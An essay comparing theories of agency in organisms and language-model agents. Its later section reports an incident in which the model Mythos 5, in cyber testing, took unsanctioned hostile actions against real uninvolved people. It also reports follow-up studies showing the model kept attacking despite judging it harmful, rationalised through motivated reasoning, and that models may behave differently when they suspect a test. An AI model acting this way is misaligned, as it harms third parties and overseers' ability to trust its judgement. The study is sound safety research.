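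One of their arguments applies directly to Levin and Resnik's minimum standard. Animals reliably end up dead from many starting points and despite many setbacks, but nobody thinks death is their goal. Levin and Resnik can answer this, because an animal's behaviour doesn't change to preserve the tendency towards death. An animal that escapes from a flood, for example, doesn't look for another way to die.

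DiFrisco and Gawne also object to the idea that agency comes in degrees all the way down to bacteria. Birds evolved from dinosaurs without wings, but saying that those dinosaurs could already fly a little wouldn't help us understand flight. This is a fair warning about words such as "intelligent", but it has less force against a narrow claim that we can check, such as that a tissue corrects errors in its own shape.

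DiFrisco and Gawne's most useful demand is that a goal correspond to something we can detect apart from the outcome. The flatworm's voltage pattern seems to meet it, since researchers can see the pattern before they cut the worm. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that the voltage then explains the result, and that calling it a goal adds nothing to the explanation. Levin and Resnik answer that such results are compatible with molecular biology, but that researchers found them by treating tissues as systems with memories and goals. This is hard to judge from past successes, because someone simply interested in electrical signals might have tried the same drug. A fairer test would be for both sides to predict the results of new experiments.

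The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that the critics are attacking claims that only some supporters of biological agency make. Ball agrees that some go too far by presenting agency as an alternative to mechanism or natural selection. But others think agency needs a mechanistic explanation, as photosynthesis does. We can describe photosynthesis as light striking molecules and moving electrons, but a name for the whole process is still useful.

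Ball also argues that natural selection leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. It explains why foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare will turn. That depends on the terrain, how close the fox is and how tired the hare is. A theory of agency would describe how animals combine such information to choose between goals.

This is a good defence of studying the behaviour, but it doesn't supply the missing theory. Biologists know how to measure photosynthesis, but they have no agreed measure of agency. Even according to the sympathetic essay in Quanta Magazine, no existing theory of agency could support a research programme. Henry Potter, who works on agency with Kevin Mitchell, suggests in the essay that researchers start by finding ways to measure different aspects of it separately.

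### Moving a gene, a heart and a beehive

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, ask whether something is a *candidate* for having goals, and leave aside whether it really has them. It is a candidate if it could be moved to a random place elsewhere in its normal environment and still maintain itself and reproduce, at least for a time. If it would survive only when fitted back into a particular position, it is probably part of something else, and any goal belongs to the larger whole.

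| What we move | What happens | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| A human gene, within the nucleus | The cell generally does not copy it, because a gene alone lacks the site where copying starts | No |
| An organ, within the body | It usually dies unless a surgeon reconnects it to the blood supply and other systems | No |
| A cell, within water or a body | Free-living cells thrive, and many body cells survive for a time, though long motor neurons do not | Usually |
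| A honeybee colony, within the countryside | It keeps growing and reproducing, and beekeepers routinely move hives | Yes |

The result depends on which environment we choose. A human chromosome passes if we move it only within the nucleus, because it contains sites where copying can start, but it fails if we move it elsewhere in the cell. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can spread copies of themselves through the genome. Some carry the instructions for the enzymes they need, and these pass. Others depend on enzymes that the first kind supply, so they pass only if the environment includes the first kind. Bourrat and Barron accept that the choice of environment is partly arbitrary and suggest using whatever the thing normally interacts with.

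Of Levin's two examples, only the piece of planarian passes the test. It can grow into a complete worm wherever it lands in a pond, whereas a frog's leg would die. Bourrat and Barron would therefore say that regrowing the leg is the frog's goal, if it is a goal at all. They warn against crediting a part with a property that belongs only to the whole. Levin could reply that the researchers got their result by treating the stump, and that the level useful for control need not be one that can survive alone.

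The test works less well for a worker honeybee. She seems to fail on reproduction because she cannot found a colony by herself, yet she will fly around an obstacle to reach a flower. Bourrat and Barron deliberately consider only the goals of survival and reproduction, so their test can help us decide *whose* survival is at stake, but we can't use it to identify everything that pursues a goal.

Bourrat and Barron separate the question of whether a system passes their test from whether a goal-based explanation of it is useful. A heart fails their test, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is a good short explanation of something that would take a book to describe in full. Biologists also make successful predictions by treating a gene as if it were trying to spread copies of itself. Even when a system is a candidate, a step-by-step mechanism is sometimes more useful, as when a biologist wants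 to know how a bacterium switches its genes on and off.

Goal-based explanations can also mislead because they are loose. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her offspring. That explanation obscured a more complicated relationship in which the workers collectively control her. The same looseness makes goal-based explanations useful for suggesting hypotheses, provided someone then tests them.

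Levin and Resnik, by contrast, define having a goal partly in terms of usefulness. This gives experimenters a clear rule, but it removes Bourrat and Barron's distinction between the heart and the whole animal. A common theory needs to keep that distinction, because failure can kill a cell but does not harm a thermostat.

### Shared tools or a shared nature

Cells give good support to the idea that the same *tools of prediction* work for people, tissues and machines. An engineer who knows about set points can understand the two-headed worm and ask sensible questions about it without knowing much biology. But the success of these tools doesn't show that a worm's tail and a thermostat have the same nature, any more than the shared equation for heated rooms and slime moulds did.

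Some evidence suggests that living things share a common nature. Levin and Resnik point out that ion channels, neurotransmitters and the electrical connections between cells are all older than brains, and that bacteria already signal electrically when they grow together in films. A regenerating tail and a brain may therefore use the same inherited machinery. This similarity goes beyond how we describe them, but it is not yet evidence of shared goals, since ion channels also keep a heart beating. The evidence does not extend to software, which has no such ancestry.

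To test how deep the inheritance goes, researchers could take a detailed finding about how nerve cells hold a memory, use it to calculate which drug and dose should erase the two-headed pattern in flatworms, and then try it on the worms. If the prediction were correct, they would have used what they know about one kind of agent to learn something new about another, which the flatworm experiments have so far done only in outline.

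## Fitting the theory to language-model agents

A regenerating worm and a human brain may use some of the same inherited mechanisms, but a language-model agent has inherited none of them. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may behave like a person without working like one. Researchers disagree about whether such systems are agents, partly because they have different ones in mind.

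### From predicting text to using tools

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) follow a piece of text through GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 whose basic design later models mostly share. The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. It represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. Ninety-six successive blocks of calculation then adjust these lists, so that the list for a word such as "play" comes to reflect the words around it. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one at random, favouring likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

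The calculations depend on 175 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. These start out random, and *pretraining* improves them. Developers show the model the beginning of a passage, such as "Elephants don't play", and compare its predictions with the token that came next. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the right token. If the right token is "chess" and the model gave it a probability of 1 per cent, the error is 4.6. At 50 per cent, it is 0.7. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the changes and moves on to another passage. GPT-3's training text came to about 300 billion tokens.

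During pretraining, nothing the model produces affects what it reads next, so it can't learn what its own outputs cause. Reinforcement learning afterwards gives it some chance to. In one method, people rate the model's replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. In another, the model attempts the same problem several times and the developers reward the better attempts. Suppose it tries four times to fix a bug, and the one attempt that passes the tests gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely and those of the others less likely.

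Developers turn the model into an agent by putting an ordinary program around it. The program sends the model a text containing the user's request, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model might reply with a request to run the tests. The program runs them, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. Apart from this text, the model has no memory of its earlier calls. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. When the text gets too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that.

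### The length of task they can finish

Small mistakes can ruin a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will complete only 36 per cent of tasks with 50 steps. An agent that runs tests can do much better because it discovers many of its mistakes in time to fix them.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, proposed measuring progress by a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models were improving fast and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.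 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, a one-hour horizon would mean a 50 per cent chance of failure per hour, and a ten-hour horizon would mean about 7 per cent.

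Models do less well when success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its everyday work, and none met its standard for employees. Reinforcement probably explains part of the difference, since answers are easier to reward when a program can check them.

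Language-model agents' long time horizons show that they can now behave *as if* they were agents, at least in software, but not that they have goals of their own. Barandiaran and Almendros had thought it was too early to say whether they could even behave this way, because they scored so far below people on tests of extended action.

### Applying the three conditions of 2009

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. They use the three conditions that Barandiaran helped set out in 2009. Their main example is a chatbot built on GPT-3, but they also discuss tools and later training methods.

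Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model fails the individuality condition because people build and maintain everything it runs on. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, because the weights only transform whatever text arrives and the hardware works the same way whatever program it runs. They add that the model is not directly affected by its own activity. This is true of a chatbot with fixed weights, but reinforcement learning changes a model's weights according to how its own attempts turned out, and the notes an agent writes affect what it does next. But neither makes the model produce or repair its own parts, so it still fails the condition.

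The normativity condition requires a system to act by norms of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model has nothing at stake, and that somebody else chose the error formula that defines its success. They also point out that a chatbot can often find the mistakes in its answer when asked, but doesn't notice them otherwise. That observation no longer holds for an agent that runs tests after every edit and responds to the failures. But their main argument still applies to agents with tools, because the agent's standard is still the user's and a failed test doesn't threaten its existence.

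They think a language model only partly fails the condition of interactional asymmetry, which requires a system to be the source of its activity. A chatbot just reacts to prompts. In an agent's loop, however, the model's output becomes part of its next input, so it can change what it reacts to. With tools, it can also change what its later actions can do, as when the bug-fixing agent installs a missing library. This comes very close to meeting the condition.

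So the argument against today's agents relies mainly on two failures, down from three for chatbots, and both come from the lack of self-maintenance. Someone who doesn't think agency requires self-maintenance has little reason to accept the verdict. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that a different philosophy of mind would give a different answer. If having a mind means representing the world and drawing inferences from those representations, a model that reads a forecast of rain and recommends an umbrella is doing the kind of thing a mind does. The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that such systems are agents and describes them as "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros object that this is too liberal, because not every output of a system is an action.

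They describe a chatbot as a "library-that-talks". Training on human writing gives its output the structure of purposeful activity, and further training keeps that output within limits people find acceptable, but they think there is no purpose behind it. This is a useful warning about chatbots, since a model can write a convincing plan for a trip to Lisbon without trying to get anyone there. The description is less convincing for an agent that revises the plan when a booking fails, because the plan's results then influence what the agent does.

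### Learning from reward

In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin takes a more generous view, which doesn't require an agent to have a metabolism. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can have a minimal kind of agency, because they learn through interaction to produce outputs that serve a goal. Those that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may even act for reasons.

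Pretraining alone is not enough to meet this standard. Training on people's ratings of single replies adds only a little, because the exchange ends before the model encounters any consequences. A model that has learned by editing code, running it and editing again comes closer, since its early actions affected both what it saw later and the reward it received.

But developers usually stop changing the weights before customers use the agent. If reinforcement makes the model an agent, the finished product is an agent partly because of its past, just as a heart has its function because of evolution. An identical file produced by luck is a problem here too, because it would do the same work without counting as an agent. We could avoid this by saying that reinforcement is only a common way to produce the right internal organisation, but we would then have to say what that organisation is.

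### Agency as a profile

Other researchers describe systems along several dimensions instead of giving a single verdict. The philosopher Leonard Dung considers how goal-directed and independent a system is, how much it can affect the world directly, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) use four dimensions: a system's independence, its effect on its surroundings, the complexity of its goals, and the range of tasks it can handle.

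Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, apply a similar approach to animals, people and machines. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan. Their profile has seven capacities:

- representing the surroundings, oneself and the available actions
- having goals and using resources to pursue them
- estimating the value of each possible action
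- choosing and starting an action
- planning and monitoring a sequence of actions
- learning from the difference between what one expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less independently

A sponge larva has a low profile. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the dust has a low profile too. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. They exclude a grain of sand drifting in a current, even if it happens to follow the same path as the larva. They say programs that only classify images are not usually considered agents, because they take no further action.

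A profile is useful because it shows what changes when developers turn a chatbot into an agent. Command-line access greatly increases the model's effect on the world. If nobody has to approve each step, it also becomes more independent. Its weights, and whatever they enable it to represent, stay the same. Learning is harder to score, because the agent can learn from a failed test during a task but may forget the lesson afterwards unless it keeps notes.

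Chai and Railton see an important difference between the goals of people and those of current AI. People and other animals form and revise their final goals, whereas an AI system mostly works out sub-goals and plans for an end that a person has given it. Barandiaran and Almendros treat much the same fact as one reason not to count the system as an agent, while Chai and Railton treat it as one low value in a profile. Further tests of the software won't settle who is right, because they disagree about what the word "agent" requires.

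Almost any system will fit somewhere in a space with seven dimensions, so a profile can also become a way to avoid making claims that could be wrong. Chai and Railton do make one such claim, that the seven capacities form a "functional kind", meaning that they work together to make the pursuit of a goal possible. If that is true, damage to one capacity should affect the others in similar ways in different agents. For example, hiding the results of its actions from a rat or a program should impair its later planning as well as its learning. If such experiments supported the claim, there would be reason to treat the seven capacities as a connected system rather than a list.

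### A different order from evolution

*How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) starts with architecture. Tomasello thinks researchers who want more human-like AI could learn from the series of distinct control systems that evolved on the way to humans, who then came to coordinate with one another through language. If these systems really do differ in kind, a profile that rates agents on sliding scales would miss the most important changes.

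A language-model agent has something like each of Tomasello's tiers, but in a strange order. It started with language, which came last in our ancestors. It adjusts its actions by feedback, though only because developers put it in a loop. Some agents write out several plans, assess them and choose one, which resembles the executive tier. Many can also check their own reasoning. But an agent can resemble a tier without having the control that tier provides. An ape that notices it is unsure takes another look inside the tube, but one model in Everitt and colleagues' block-building test wrote that it should repeat its measurements and then didn't.

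Developers have changed these systems a great deal since then, so the example may not describe current models. But it suggests that we should test whether an agent's written doubts change what it does next, not only whether it can express them.

### Shea's unity of purpose

The philosopher Nicholas Shea explains in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* why such a failure might matter to agency itself. His proposal, which he summarised in April 2026, starts from two ways of attributing goals.

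Dennett's intentional stance works only if the system's behaviour is fairly coherent, so it already requires coherence. Other philosophers think that goals are real internal states that help to cause behaviour. On that view, a system could have many goals and an excellent means of pursuing each, yet achieve none of them because they undermine one another. Shea therefore thinks that anyone who takes this view should add coherence as a separate dimension of agency.

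He uses "coherence" to mean, roughly, that an agent should not act in ways that defeat its own purposes. Suppose the traveller pays €30 extra for a flight that arrives an hour earlier, then saves €10 by taking a bus from the airport that is an hour slower than the train. Either choice could be sensible by itself, but together they leave her €20 poorer and get her there no earlier. To avoid this, she has to weigh time against money in roughly the same way each time she chooses.

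The danger grows as an agent becomes more sophisticated. A thermostat can't work against itself in this way because it has only one goal. A person has many goals and many ways to pursue them, and Shea says substantial incoherence is normal in human action. He thinks a system is more of an agent if it has better mechanisms for keeping its goals and representations consistent. The thermostat ranks low on this dimension because it doesn't need them. Shea concludes that engineers will have to build these mechanisms into AI agents or produce them by training.

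One could object that coherence makes something a *better* agent, not *more* of an agent. A person who keeps abandoning diets is still an agent. Shea's view allows for this because he treats coherence as a matter of degree. The objection seems weak at the extreme, because if a system reversed its priorities at every step, it would be hard to say what any of its actions were for.

### Do models keep their goals?

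The evidence on whether language models have consistent preferences is mixed. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking more consistently. In the same year Ariba Khan and colleagues found that models' stated preferences were very unstable when the question format changed. A model may therefore have consistent preferences under one question format and different ones under another.

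Both studies concern what models choose when asked. The 2025 study of goal drift looked at how models act over a long task. The best agent kept its assigned goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version, though every model drifted to some degree. Models have improved rapidly since then, and newer ones may well drift less. But a test with one clear goal doesn't show what an agent does when its task conflicts with the limits on how it may do that task.

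### When a model acts against its own answers

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers a reason to study that conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access switched on. The model was supposed to work on a simulated network, but in the most serious case it took hostile action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, which took place without the safeguards Anthropic normally applies to its generally released models.

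In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulation. They took the summary the model would work from just before a hostile step and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person it was targeting was real and uninvolved. Starting from the same summary, they either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the person and the limits of the test.

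With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

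The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. But ignorance alone doesn't easily explain the main result for Mythos 5, because the same summary led to the right answer in one setting and the wrong action in the other.

In one sense, Mythos 5 had too much unity here, since it pursued its task despite strong reasons to stop. But the goal it pursued did not agree with the judgement it could express. Shea's proposal covers both unity of purpose and consistency among representations, and this case suggests that we should measure them separately, because an agent can be single-minded and still fail to act on what it can work out.

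The model's reasoning was also biased towards carrying out the task. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the person was real. For example, Mythos 5 treated signs that someone used AI tools as evidence that the person was an AI. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning". It restores a kind of coherence by making the belief fit the plan, even though the evidence called for changing the plan.

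A simpler possibility is that training may have taught the model one way to answer questions and another way to carry out long technical tasks, without much connection between them. The written reasoning gives this some support, because models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. However, written reasoning may leave out things that affect a model's behaviour. Researchers could identify what represents "this person is real" inside the network when the model answers the question, then check whether that representation is active during the attack. If it is, the model is pursuing its goal despite that judgement. Otherwise, the judgement never reached the part of the process that chose the action.

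A larger experiment with 100 simulated scenarios shows that we also need to know why an agent doesn't do something. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60 per cent of runs, while two other models, including GPT-5.5, never did. When models stopped short, some mainly reasoned that the action was harmful or outside the task, but Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attempt the final step if those obstacles were removed. To distinguish the two kinds of restraint, we would have to remove the obstacles and see whether the models then act, much as Kenton and colleagues changed the ice under the mouse.

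Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often in this experiment. But they also more often suspected that it was a test of their conduct, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion. The experiments cover only cybersecurity tasks, so we can infer little from them about how consistent the same models are when they book flights or fix ordinary bugs.

### People don't always act on their answers either

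In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited refused to serve them. Months later he wrote to ask whether each would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90 per cent of those that replied said no. The people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who had served the couple, so the result doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent. In the experiment with Mythos 5, the copy that answered the question was also not the copy that went on with the task, but this matters less because both copies had the same weights and started from the same summary.

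A closer human parallel comes from an experiment that John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973. They sent theology students to another building to give a talk, and on the way each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help. Of those who believed they were late, only 10 per cent did. Students whose talk was about the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a stranger, were not significantly more likely to help than the others. Most of these students would surely have said that people should help a man in distress. A task in progress can apparently keep people from acting on a judgement too.

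It is therefore unreasonable to deny that Mythos 5 is an agent simply because its actions and answers conflict, since many of the students would not be agents by that standard either. But the similarity may be limited. Failing to stop for someone while in a hurry is different from continuing to attack someone after repeatedly receiving information that the person is real. People can also repair such conflicts. A student who later realises what happened may feel ashamed and behave differently next time, and friends may hold the student to that change.

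Software agents could have a substitute for this. The program around the model could require it to answer the direct question about harm before any step that can't be undone, and block the step if the answer was yes. The check would need to last for the whole task, because in some runs a model dropped one target after considering the harm and later attacked another. If the check worked, it would make the combined system more coherent, though part of that coherence would come from the program around the model.

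### The five cases compared

In the table, "disputed" means that researchers disagree or that the evidence is mixed. "Untested" means that nobody seems to have run a clear experiment on that kind of agent.

| Criterion | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Rat | Person | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses feedback from its actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maintains and repairs itself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
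| Is the source of its activity, in the sense of the 2009 conditions | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Has goals that come from its own history of selection, learning or training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Makes consistent choices | Disputed | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Disputed |
| Responds at once when an outcome loses its value | Yes | Untested | Yes, until a habit forms | Yes, except for habits | Untested |
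| Stops an action that no longer makes a difference | No | Untested | Yes, except for habits | Yes, except for habits | Untested |
| Compares possible actions before choosing | No | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Acts because of beliefs, desires and intentions | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Follows a shared rule as a rule | No | No | Untested | Yes | Untested |
| Has ways to keep its goals and judgements consistent | No | Untested | Untested | Yes, imperfectly | Disputed |
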